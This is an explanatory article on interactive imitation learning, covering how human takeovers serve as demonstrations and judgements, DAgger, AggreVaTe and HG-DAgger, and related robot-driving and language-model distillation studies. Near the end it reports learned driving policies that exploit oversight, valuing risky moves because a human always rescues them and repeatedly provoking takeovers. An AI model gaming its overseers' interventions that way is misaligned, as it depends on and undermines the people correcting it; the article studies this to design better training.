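# Human interventions as demonstration and evaluation in interactive imitation learning

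## What does a person tell a learning machine by taking over from it?

Interactive imitation learning is a way of training machines, so far mostly robots and vehicles, in which a person gives feedback while the machine acts and the machine's behaviour changes as a result. It is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from someone who already has it. In the older, non-interactive kind, the person only records examples for the system to learn from. In the interactive kind, the system being trained, called the learner, does the task itself while a person, called the overseer, watches and can take control or stop it. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, give two reasons for training this way: feedback points the learner directly to better behaviour, which it would otherwise have to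 find by trial and error, and it concerns situations the learner actually encounters.

Suppose a car is learning to drive around a walled track. It keeps to the middle for a while, then starts drifting towards the right wall. The overseer grabs the wheel, steers back to the middle and lets go, and the car carries on alone. The takeover is an intervention, and the steering that follows is a correction. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ran much the same experiment in *Expert Intervention Learning*, using a one-tenth-scale car in a straight hallway and around a sharp right-hand turn.

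When an overseer takes the wheel of a car that is drifting toward a wall, the takeover expresses a judgement that the drift has become unacceptable. The steering that follows shows the machine what to do when the car is already near the wall and pointing at it. The overseer could also have taken the wheel in the seconds before the drift but didn't, so the driving then was tolerable. It wasn't necessarily correct, since the overseer might have preferred a different line and not cared enough to intervene.

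Spencer and colleagues sort their recordings this way. They count the early part of the car's own driving as good enough and the last part before the takeover as bad, and they add the overseer's steering to a set of actions to copy. The categories can overlap, because at the start of a correction the overseer is steering well but the car is still in a bad position. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) also allows for this overlap. It starts the bad stretch shortly before the takeover, since people need time to react, and ends it shortly before the driver hands control back.

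### What the takeover leaves open

Spencer and colleagues treat the last fifteen steps before a person takes over, about three metres, as bad, mainly because their car plans that far ahead. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it cannot show which steering choice caused the trouble.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, offer a model that makes the difficulty plain. Their overseer keeps a running total of the learner's recent errors and steps in when the total passes a personal limit:

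c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(sₙ, aₙ) > α

Here c measures how bad it is to take action a in situation s, n is the number of recent steps the overseer considers, and α is the limit on their total c. If n is thirty, either one violent swerve or thirty slight drifts to the right can push the total past α, and the takeover looks the same in both cases. An inattentive overseer has a higher α and takes over later, when more harmless actions are mixed in with the harmful ones.

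A late takeover also teaches the learner something different from a prompt one. If the overseer catches a straying vehicle just before it hits a tree, the learner gets an example of how to avoid trees but none of how to stay on the path. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues found that learning from late interventions worked less well overall than learning from prompt ones. Their human overseers were sometimes late without being asked to be. Some missed the error, and others saw it but waited to find out whether the learner would recover.

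The way a person steers after taking over is not necessarily the best way. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer with two separate functions, one for when to intervene and one for how to act afterwards, and a person who is good at the first may not be good at the second. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and their corrections scored below both a controller that already did those tasks well and people's full demonstrations. In the track experiment by Spencer and colleagues, the overseer's recoveries were jerky. A car that learned from the recoveries alone stopped hitting the wall but weaved, and its steering was almost twice as jerky as in the human's own demonstrations.

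A takeover also doesn't show how severe the drift was, because it is a yes-or-no signal. Spencer and colleagues give each combination of situation and action a cost score Q(s, a), and training pushes the score of anything in the bad stretch above a threshold B. They set B to zero and remark that its exact value does not matter. A lapse that barely warranted a takeover therefore imposes the same constraint as one that would have wrecked the car. Zhu and colleagues get around this by asking the overseer, after a takeover, roughly how much error had built up before it.

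### States, actions and values

A state is the part of the situation at one moment that matters for the task, such as the car's position, heading and speed. An action is what the learner does in that state, such as turning the wheel by some angle. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can give a single action for each state or assign a probability to each available action, written π(a | s). Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

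Reward is a number given at each step that encodes the goal. A designer might give the car one point per metre and take away a hundred for a crash. A value function estimates the total reward that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state, if the learner keeps following its policy. The total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. When a car is half a metre from a wall and heading for it, it has lost no points yet, but the value of its state is already low. An overseer who grabs the wheel at that point is responding to what is about to happen, so interventions look more like judgements of value than of reward.

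In interactive imitation learning, the algorithm often has no reward to learn from. Celemin and colleagues write that the objective is commonly in the teacher's mind, so the algorithm has to rely on whatever feedback the teacher gives.

Where a reward exists, a takeover can corrupt it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose grasp starts to slip and a person who takes over and completes the lift. Because the lift earns a reward, an algorithm that credits the whole trajectory will raise its estimate of the slipping grasp, the action that needed correcting. One remedy is a critic (a learned value function) that scores the actions before a takeover without counting any success after it. Similarly, if a person had to rescue the car four times during a lap, completing the lap is poor evidence that the driving before each rescue was good.

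Behavioural cloning uses neither rewards nor values. Someone records an expert's states and actions, and supervised learning adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over the recording, making the recorded actions as probable as possible. This treats every recorded action as correct, which is fine for a recording of good driving but causes problems for the episode on the track. Cloning the whole episode teaches the car to drift, while cloning only the overseer's steering teaches it to get away from a wall but does not discourage it from going there.

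### An action to copy and a judgement on an action

Behavioural cloning treats human input as demonstration, an action for the learner to copy. The other main kind of input is evaluative feedback, a signal of how good the learner's own behaviour was. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, distinguish feedback on "how to improve" from feedback on "how well" the learner is doing. They call the first kind corrective feedback, and it also includes hints such as "a little more to the left". Dog trainers who work with a clicker use purely evaluative feedback, since they never show the dog how to sit.

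A demonstration tells the learner more than an evaluation does. The car in the experiment by Spencer and colleagues chooses at each step from a fixed library of 64 short manoeuvres. Rejecting one leaves 63 candidates, while demonstrating the right one leaves none to search. Evaluations are easier to give, though, since a passenger who could never drive a rally car can still tell when the driving is bad. Celemin and colleagues accordingly rank demonstrations as both the most informative kind of feedback and the most demanding of the person. The effect of a wrong demonstration is also fairly easy to see and to outweigh with correct ones, whereas a mistaken punishment doesn't show the learner a better action and can take many further signals to undo.

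An intervention is both a demonstration and an evaluation. Celemin and colleagues mention in passing that some assessment of the behaviour implicitly comes before any correction, and *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) includes this step in its notation. The teacher first judges whether the robot's action in the current state is suboptimal, and gives feedback only if it is. The data then contain both the action the robot took and the action the human wanted. Behavioural cloning keeps only the human's action, so it loses the judgement that the robot's action was suboptimal.

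Some systems use takeovers as both demonstration and evaluation. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes Sirius, an earlier system for robots already at work, as using takeovers both as labels to copy and as evidence of how much people trust the robot.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, separated the evaluation in a correction from the demonstration, using a real humanoid robot. The robot stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups, and during eight to ten runs of each task a person nudged its arm when it needed help. The researchers then trained a detector to recognise when a correction was needed. When they trained it on states from the middle of corrections, it never fired in ten unassisted runs, presumably because the person's hand had already changed those states. When they trained it on the five states just before each correction,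 it fired in all ten. The person's judgement therefore applies to the states before the correction, when the robot was still acting alone.

They then tested how useful the nudges themselves were. One version of the robot copied them. Another used them only to learn which directions of movement were worth trying, and used the task's reward to learn how far to move.

| Successes in 12 trials | Tray stacking | Marker insertion | Cup stacking |
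|---|---|---|---|
| Robot without corrections | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Robot that copied the nudges | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Robot that used them as guidance | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Copying the nudges seems to have made tray stacking worse than leaving the robot alone. Twelve trials is a small sample, and the copying version also had a wider range of movements to get wrong, so copying may not explain the whole gap. Still, the nudges clearly contained useful information that simple imitation missed.

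### Five forms of oversight

Taking the wheel is only one way to supervise a learner, and the choice of arrangement decides which messages exist at all.

| Form of oversight | Who controls the car | What the overseer supplies | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling afterwards | The learner throughout | The right action for each state the learner visited | An action |
| Taking over | The learner, then the overseer during a correction | A moment of takeover and a stretch of steering | Both |
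| Emergency stop only | The learner until the stop | A stop | A judgement |
| Blended control | Both together during a correction | A push on the controls, which the system mixes with the learner's action | Both |
| The machine asks for help | The learner until it asks, then the overseer | Steering at a moment the learner chose | An action |

In DAgger, the algorithm from which much of the field descends, the overseer labels the learner's states afterwards. Because the overseer labels every state, good or bad, the labels provide no separate judgement of the learner's actions. One could measure how far the learner's action was from the label, but a large distance does not necessarily mean that the overseer objected to the action, since there may be two good ways around an obstacle.

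In human-gated methods, the overseer decides when to take over, so the timing of a takeover reflects the overseer's opinion of the learner's behaviour. In robot-gated methods, the learner decides, typically when it estimates that a state is unfamiliar or risky, so the timing reflects that estimate instead. A period without intervention also no longer implies that the overseer approves. Robot-gated methods are appealing partly because they let one person look after several robots, so the overseer may be watching a different one.

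An emergency stop is the simplest intervention, because it doesn't show the learner what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models it as the probability, for each state and action, that the overseer will press the button. Even so, Spencer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a learner can use stops alone to become nearly as good as its design permits at avoiding situations where the overseer would step in.

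Blended control restores some of the missing information about severity. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computes the executed action as (1 − α) times the human's action plus α times the policy's, where α is now the learner's share of control, not the limit in the earlier formula. The learner's share shrinks when the person pushes harder, because a hard push may mean the person wants a quicker correction. It also shrinks when the two disagree about direction or when the policy is in unfamiliar territory. The recorded action is therefore partly the learner's own, but this did not seem to hurt performance. On two real-world tasks, the resulting policies succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than policies trained on full takeovers. However, two of the researchers gave those corrections themselves, and the gains were smaller with novices.

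In all of these arrangements except the labelling, the overseer may have something more urgent to do than teach. A person who grabs the wheel is trying to prevent a crash, and the training data are a by-product. An algorithm that learns a policy from these data can easily penalise twenty-nine harmless steering choices along with one bad one, or mistake an overseer's lapse of attention for approval. Which of the overseer's signals can the algorithm safely rely on?

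## Why collect corrections in situations the learner itself creates?

The easiest information for an algorithm to use from an overseer is the action to take in a given state, called an action label. Behavioural cloning uses only these labels, and only in states the overseer reached while demonstrating. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects action labels in states the learner reaches. Papers on DAgger call the person or program that supplies the labels the "expert".

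### How small errors compound

Suppose someone records ten careful laps of a walled track. The car stays near the middle, so the recording contains almost no examples of a car close to a wall. A policy cloned from these laps will sometimes steer slightly wrong. Each error moves the car slightly further from the recorded positions, so the policy has less relevant data to go on and is more likely to err again. The gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called covariate shift, and the resulting accumulation of errors is called compounding error.

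Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Say the task lasts T steps, and in states the expert visits, the cloned policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar and it errs at every step from then on. A first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε. If J is the total cost of running a policy and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

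J(cloned policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With T = 100 steps and an error rate ε of 1%, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows a mistake at every step. If errors didn't compound, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or one.

Errors don't always compound that severely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each answer to produce the next. A wrong answer makes the following answers wrong too, until a second error cancels the first. At a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items.

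### DAgger step by step

The same 2011 paper introduced DAgger, which repeats four steps:

1. Run a mixture of the expert and the current policy for T steps. At each step, the expert's action controls the car with probability β, and otherwise the learner's action does.
2. Record the states along the way, and get the expert's action for every one of them, whoever was in control.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
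4. Train a new policy on the whole collection with ordinary supervised learning.

After N rounds, the algorithm returns whichever policy does best in a validation test.

The policy that runs in round i is πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, where π* is the expert and π̂ᵢ is the learner's latest policy. β typically starts at 1, which makes the first round an ordinary demonstration. It can then drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Shrinking it gradually is useful because early policies can be so poor that they spend their time in states no better policy would visit. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

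On the track, the car might drift towards the right wall after the second round. The expert labels the drifting states with a left turn, so the third policy has examples of what to do there. That policy may make new mistakes, which the next round of labels will cover. Keeping the old data also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest round could learn to escape from walls but get worse at ordinary driving.

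### Why one of the policies must do well in its own states

The proof borrows from no-regret online learning. In a simple example, a forecaster must choose a forecasting rule each morning, before seeing that day's weather. The forecaster's average regret is the difference between their average error over many days and that of the best single rule in hindsight. A no-regret method drives this difference to zero whatever the weather. One such method is to pick, each morning, the rule that would have done best on all the days so far. This works when the measure of error has a suitable shape (strong convexity is enough).

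DAgger's retraining does the same thing, with rounds in place of days. The error in round i is the new policy's disagreement with the expert in the states of that round, and with β at zero, those are states the policy itself produced. The no-regret property then gives

average error of each policy in its own states ≤ ε_N + average regret

Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds together. At least one policy in the sequence must be no worse than average, so its error in the states it creates itself is at most ε_N plus the regret. Behavioural cloning has no such guarantee. A positive β adds another term, because the expert then helps create some of the states, but this term shrinks as β does. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. Spencer and colleagues later extended this argument to interventions.

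It remains to turn disagreements into costs. Compare a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes with a run in which the expert starts one step earlier. Only one step of control differs, and it matters only if the two would have acted differently there. Let u be the most that a single different action can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. The extra step then costs at most u times the probability of disagreement, and adding up all T steps gives

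J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

For DAgger, ε becomes ε_N and the bound gains a small constant.

The constant u measures how hard it is for the expert to recover from a mistake. If the expert can straighten the car within a few steps, u is small. At the edge of a cliff, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be close to T, which makes the bound quadratic again. With T = 100 and a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most about 1 if u is 1, 5 if u is 5, and 100 if u is 100.

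This comparison slightly favors DAgger. Cloning's 1% is an error rate in the expert's states, while DAgger's 1% is an error rate in the learner's states, which are messier and probably harder to get right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the learner being able to achieve a low loss in the states it visits. If no available policy can do that, ε_N stays high and the guarantee is weak.

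### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from a shrunken version of the image. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were all much alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering. The kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds of SMILe, an earlier interactive method whose controller chooses at random among the policies it has trained. Each round of DAgger used one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

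In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do when already touching one. DAgger's policies ran into obstacles during training and learned to get free. On stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300 units in length, they travelled about 2,980 units when β dropped to zero after the first round and about 3,030 when β halved each round. The researchers suspect that the occasional expert action freed Mario, which made the data more varied. But too much help made learning much slower, as happened when β shrank by only a tenth each round.

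The third test was reading handwritten words letter by letter. A program that read each letter on its own got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always supplying the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained the program with its own guess of the previous letter as the input, reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, presumably because the previous guess is only a small part of the program's input.

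*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that the expert's knowledge also affects how much DAgger helps. It compares three kinds of expert on a planning problem. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly with the expert that had full information, and only marginal gains with the other two.

### What a label leaves out

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger's expert as answering two questions: whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. The algorithm records only the second answer and leaves the learner's own action out of the dataset. For example, if the expert would steer ten degrees left in a bend, the label is ten degrees left whether the learner steered eleven degrees left or forty degrees right.

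Labelling both good and bad stretches is also a lot of work, and people find it awkward to give correct actions while control keeps switching between them and the policy, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes.

The missing judgement can matter a great deal. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is always to go straight, which is easy to predict. A policy that drives off immediately may therefore agree with the expert more often than one that stays on the road and sometimes misjudges a bend. DAgger counts all disagreements equally, so it may learn to drive off the cliff.

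### Replacing the label with a cost

Their alternative is AggreVaTe, short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate". In each run, the learner drives until a randomly chosen step and then tries an action, which can be random. The expert then takes over and drives to the end, and the algorithm records the total cost from the tried action onwards. This total estimates the expert's cost-to-go, a value function that counts costs instead of rewards. After each round, the algorithm selects the policy whose actions have the lowest expected cost-to-go on all the data so far.

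AggreVaTe scores an action by how well the expert can recover from it, so the expert provides an evaluation without having to identify the right action. A swerve gets a low cost if the expert can fix it in a second and a very high one if it sends the car over a cliff. The procedure resembles a takeover, but the handover happens at a random moment, so its timing doesn't indicate how well the learner was driving.

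Because the training data now reflect how serious each error is, the guarantee no longer needs the constant u. With enough rounds and data,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tε_class

where ε_class is the average cost-to-go that the best available policy gives up at each step compared with the best action.

AggreVaTe needs more data than DAgger, because a 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one cost estimate. Ross and Bagnell suggest using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it. AggreVaTe also requires a way to measure the cost, which many imitation problems lack.

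A subtler problem is that the estimates assume an expert will finish the run. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs, and only the expert can drive it safely. The expert's cost-to-go will be lower on that road, so the learner will take it and eventually fall off, even if it could have managed a longer, safer route.

### When interaction beats recordings

For years, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it proves less than people had thought. The bound takes a per-step error rate as given and works out how much damage it can do. They asked instead how many recorded runs a learner needs when cloning maximises the sum of log π(a | s), as it usually does in practice. Assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state and that the learner's set of candidate policies,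 Π, includes the expert's. Then, with n recorded runs and probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task doesn't appear, except that R may grow with it.

The proof depends on the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert at least once in a run. That chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. A low chance of disagreement in the expert's runs therefore means an equally low chance in the learner's. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive algorithm can improve on this in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, cloned policies did not get noticeably worse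 as the tasks got longer.

This result relies on some favourable assumptions, including that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. Much of the later work examines what happens when an assumption fails or the method of counting changes.

*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts individual labels instead of runs, because labelling a whole run is expensive. Its variant of DAgger requests one label per run, at a randomly chosen state, and updates the policy immediately. If an interactive label costs C times as much as one recorded step, the method has a better guarantee than cloning when C is well below R/u, where R is the maximum total reward and u is the most reward the expert can lose from one mistake. When R is 100 and u is 2, interaction is worthwhile unless labels cost roughly 50 times as much as recorded steps. In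 simulated robot control with 1,000-step runs, the method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it helped less on the easier tasks.

When actions are continuous, like steering angles, a learner cannot match the expert exactly, as it can with a button press. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can make errors compound far worse than quadratically. They construct systems that settle on their own after a disturbance and have smooth, predictable experts. In these systems, a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on expert data can have an execution error that exceeds its training error by a factor exponential in the length of the task. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. Policies that commit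 to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and the researchers prove that sufficiently varied expert data can prevent it. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. These examples are constructed, and the simulated walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no such exponential growth in error.

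Foster and colleagues themselves give a two-step example in which the expert's first move is too complicated to learn from a modest number of runs. DAgger still does well because it can give up on copying that move and learn to make up for it at the second step. Foster and colleagues also construct a case where the kind of feedback AggreVaTe uses is enormously more useful than labels, but only in states the learner reaches, and adding it to the expert's own runs does not help.

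In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the same base model, so that the student could in principle copy it, ordinary training on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and distillation on the student's own answers did not improve accuracy or speed. When the training answers came from a source the student could not fully copy, such as a much stronger model, ordinary training fell well short of that source. They also proved that recordings can be inadequate even in a one-step task, where errors cannot compound, because the expert may rarely give the kinds of answers the student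 can learn.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that the benefit of training on the student's own answers depends on the training objective. In its experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, one common objective worked about equally well regardless of who wrote the answers, while another worked clearly better with the student's own.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that an algorithm called OVI can infer evaluations from DAgger's labels. OVI searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's. It then shifts the learner towards actions that this function scores highly, and repeats. The learner doesn't have to reproduce the expert's arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Recordings aren't enough for this in general, because even with two candidate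 value functions, the number of runs required can grow with the number of states. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was equally large but got worse as it shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) models an expert who follows a good policy but acts at random some fraction of the time. The learner tries to match the good policy without the slips. With only recordings of the expert, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert acts at random in 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of 100-step runs contain no random actions. If the expert instead labels the states the learner reaches, a bad label doesn't send the run off course, and the number of runs needed grows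 roughly with the square of the task's length. This assumes the learner knows how often and in what way the expert slips, which is optimistic for a human expert.

Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong can also make it worse. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a student model only on competition mathematics problems it was currently failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they tested, even as the student's agreement with its teacher kept improving. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training wasn't concentrated on failures. Unlike DAgger, which labels whole runs, an overseer who takes over only when something goes wrong provides no labels for the stretches the learner handled well.

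## What changes when the overseer decides when to take over?

DAgger's guarantees assume that the expert gives the right label in every state. A planning program can do this easily, but people are bad at naming the right action for a machine they aren't controlling.

### Steering without control

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to dodge trees. After the first round, the drone flew itself while a pilot showed the correct steering on a joystick that had no effect on the flight. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply, because pilots normally turn a little, watch the result and adjust. Without seeing the effect of their input, the pilot tended to turn too hard, and a learner that copies such labels quickly gets worse.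 The pilot also had to react to movements they didn't expect, so the labels came late. The researchers added a line to the video that slid sideways with the joystick, and they let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed.

Slow replay doesn't fully solve the problem. In Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Policies trained on sixty demonstrations given with a game controller succeeded about 60% of the time. Policies trained on twenty demonstrations plus labels for forty of the robot's own attempts, which the students watched at half speed, succeeded about 40% of the time. Five of the students then drove the arm again and tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. The correlation between the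 two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap, because the robot also got into awkward positions that called for more complicated actions, which are harder to learn.

DAgger can let the expert's actions take effect some of the time by raising β, the probability that the expert controls a given step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that sharing control this way can make a driver overcorrect. If only some of the driver's commands reach the wheels, the car responds weakly and late, so the driver turns harder, overshoots and has to correct back. Aircraft pilots can set off oscillations in the same way. Switching between two controllers can also cause instability, even when each is stable alone. A higher β gives the driver more control, but it also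 makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations.

### How HG-DAgger works

The remedy in human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, is to let the overseer decide when to take control and keep all of it until they hand it back:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the learner drive until the overseer judges that it has entered an unsafe state.
3. The overseer takes over, steers back to a safe state and returns control.
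4. Add the states and actions from the overseer's stretches to the dataset, and leave out the learner's.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and repeat from step 2.

The states that the overseer considers safe make up the permitted set, P. A gating function g(x) equals 0 when the state x is in P and 1 when it isn't. The combined policy that drives in round i is then

πᵢ(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_Nᵢ(o)

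where π_H is the human's policy, π_Nᵢ is the learner's and o is what the learner observes of the state x. This resembles DAgger's mixture with g in place of β, but g depends on the state instead of a coin toss, so it stays at 1 for a whole recovery. The formula uses both x and o because the human may notice things that the learner's sensors miss. Some takeovers will therefore have reasons that the learner has no way of learning.

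Nobody writes down the permitted set. The overseer just has a sense of it, and each takeover gives some evidence of where its boundary lies. HG-DAgger uses that evidence to estimate risk. Its learner is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all propose an action. They tend to agree in situations that the training data cover well and to disagree elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues call the disagreement "doubt" and compute it as

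d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. For a car with two outputs, this means taking the variance of the proposed steering angles and the variance of the proposed speeds, squaring both, adding them and taking the square root.

The algorithm logs the doubt at each takeover. The risk threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, whose entries come from the policies most like the finished one. The estimated permitted set contains every state with doubt at or below τ.

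HG-DAgger treats the timing of a takeover as a judgement by the overseer, but uses it only to estimate risk. The policy itself learns from the overseer's steering alone. The risk estimate also relies on the networks disagreeing when the overseer is alarmed. If they all make the same mistake, their disagreement will be low when the overseer takes over.

### The driving experiments

Kelly and colleagues had a car weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 human labels, and then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In DAgger, the human controlled each step with probability β, which started at 0.85 and shrank by 15% after each round, reaching about 0.44 in the fifth.

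In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger's policies became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag in the steering made the labels worse. HG-DAgger needed fewer labels in its last round because the learner was mostly avoiding unsafe situations.

The risk threshold was tested by starting the trained policy inside and outside the estimated permitted set, using the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds for both.

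| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The collision rate was about 12 times lower inside the set, and the departure rate about 20 times lower. Differences like these could appear at any threshold if doubt is a good measure of risk. But the overseer's timing did supply a sensible cutoff, since on 40 random road layouts the threshold from the takeovers was close to the best one for separating clear road from obstacles and roadside.

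Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. DAgger had one of each, and cloning had one collision and six departures. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's, by a measure that compares how often each steering angle occurs. They warn that there was too little driving for much statistical significance and treat the result as a reason for more real-world tests. The published rates imply that DAgger and cloning were each tested for only about a kilometre, and DAgger had only two more incidents than HG-DAgger.

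Unlike labelling afterwards, HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. It is still used, though. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies it to several robots that share a policy for each task. That version also filters the human's actions around the switch of control, because operators may hesitate or move abruptly there and so give poor demonstrations even with full control.

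### Is copying the corrections enough?

HG-DAgger leaves out the stretches when the learner is in control, so it loses the record of how the learner got into trouble. Spencer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. A learner starts in state s₀ and can go left or right. Left leads to s₁, which the overseer considers bad, and right avoids it. Whenever the learner enters s₁, the overseer takes over and goes left. HG-DAgger's new data then contain only examples of going left in s₁.

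The learner's policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, so nothing it learns about s₁ changes what it does in s₀. Each policy gets a penalty of 1 for every bad state on its path and 1 for every recovery action it gets wrong.

| Choice in s₀ | Choice in s₁ | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for copying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
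| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger minimises only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of them always goes left at the start, gets into the bad state and then copies the overseer's recovery perfectly. More data won't break the tie, because every further run with this policy gives the learner the same demonstration. The policy that always goes right would choose wrongly in s₁, but it also scores zero because it never gets there. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a learner can become nearly optimal at copying recoveries and still do "arbitrarily poorly" at avoiding the need for them. Their algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning, trains on both columns.

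The example is a bit unfair to HG-DAgger, because Kelly and colleagues start their dataset with full demonstrations. A single demonstration from s₀ would presumably show the overseer going right, and the lookup table would copy that. The problem returns when the learner makes its mistake in a state that neither the demonstrations nor the corrections cover, such as one several seconds before the overseer starts to worry.

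It is also a worst case. The small car that learned from recoveries alone stopped hitting the wall, although it weaved. On the sharp turn, it needed 223 steps of human control, compared with 311 for Expert Intervention Learning.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, describe a related failure in a learner that estimates the value of its actions from drives in which a human steps in when necessary. The learner can assign a high value to heading for the edge of the road, because a human always takes over and good driving follows. A policy that maximises this value may keep provoking takeovers and then fail when nobody is there to help. Li, Peng and Zhou address this by adding a penalty at the first step of each takeover.

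### Giving corrections more weight

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) keep the data recorded while the learner was in control, but weight parts of the data differently. Their overseers watched a simulated robot arm through a web browser and could take control by holding a button on a smartphone and moving the phone. The two tasks were threading a rod through a ring, and putting a pod into a coffee machine and closing the lid.

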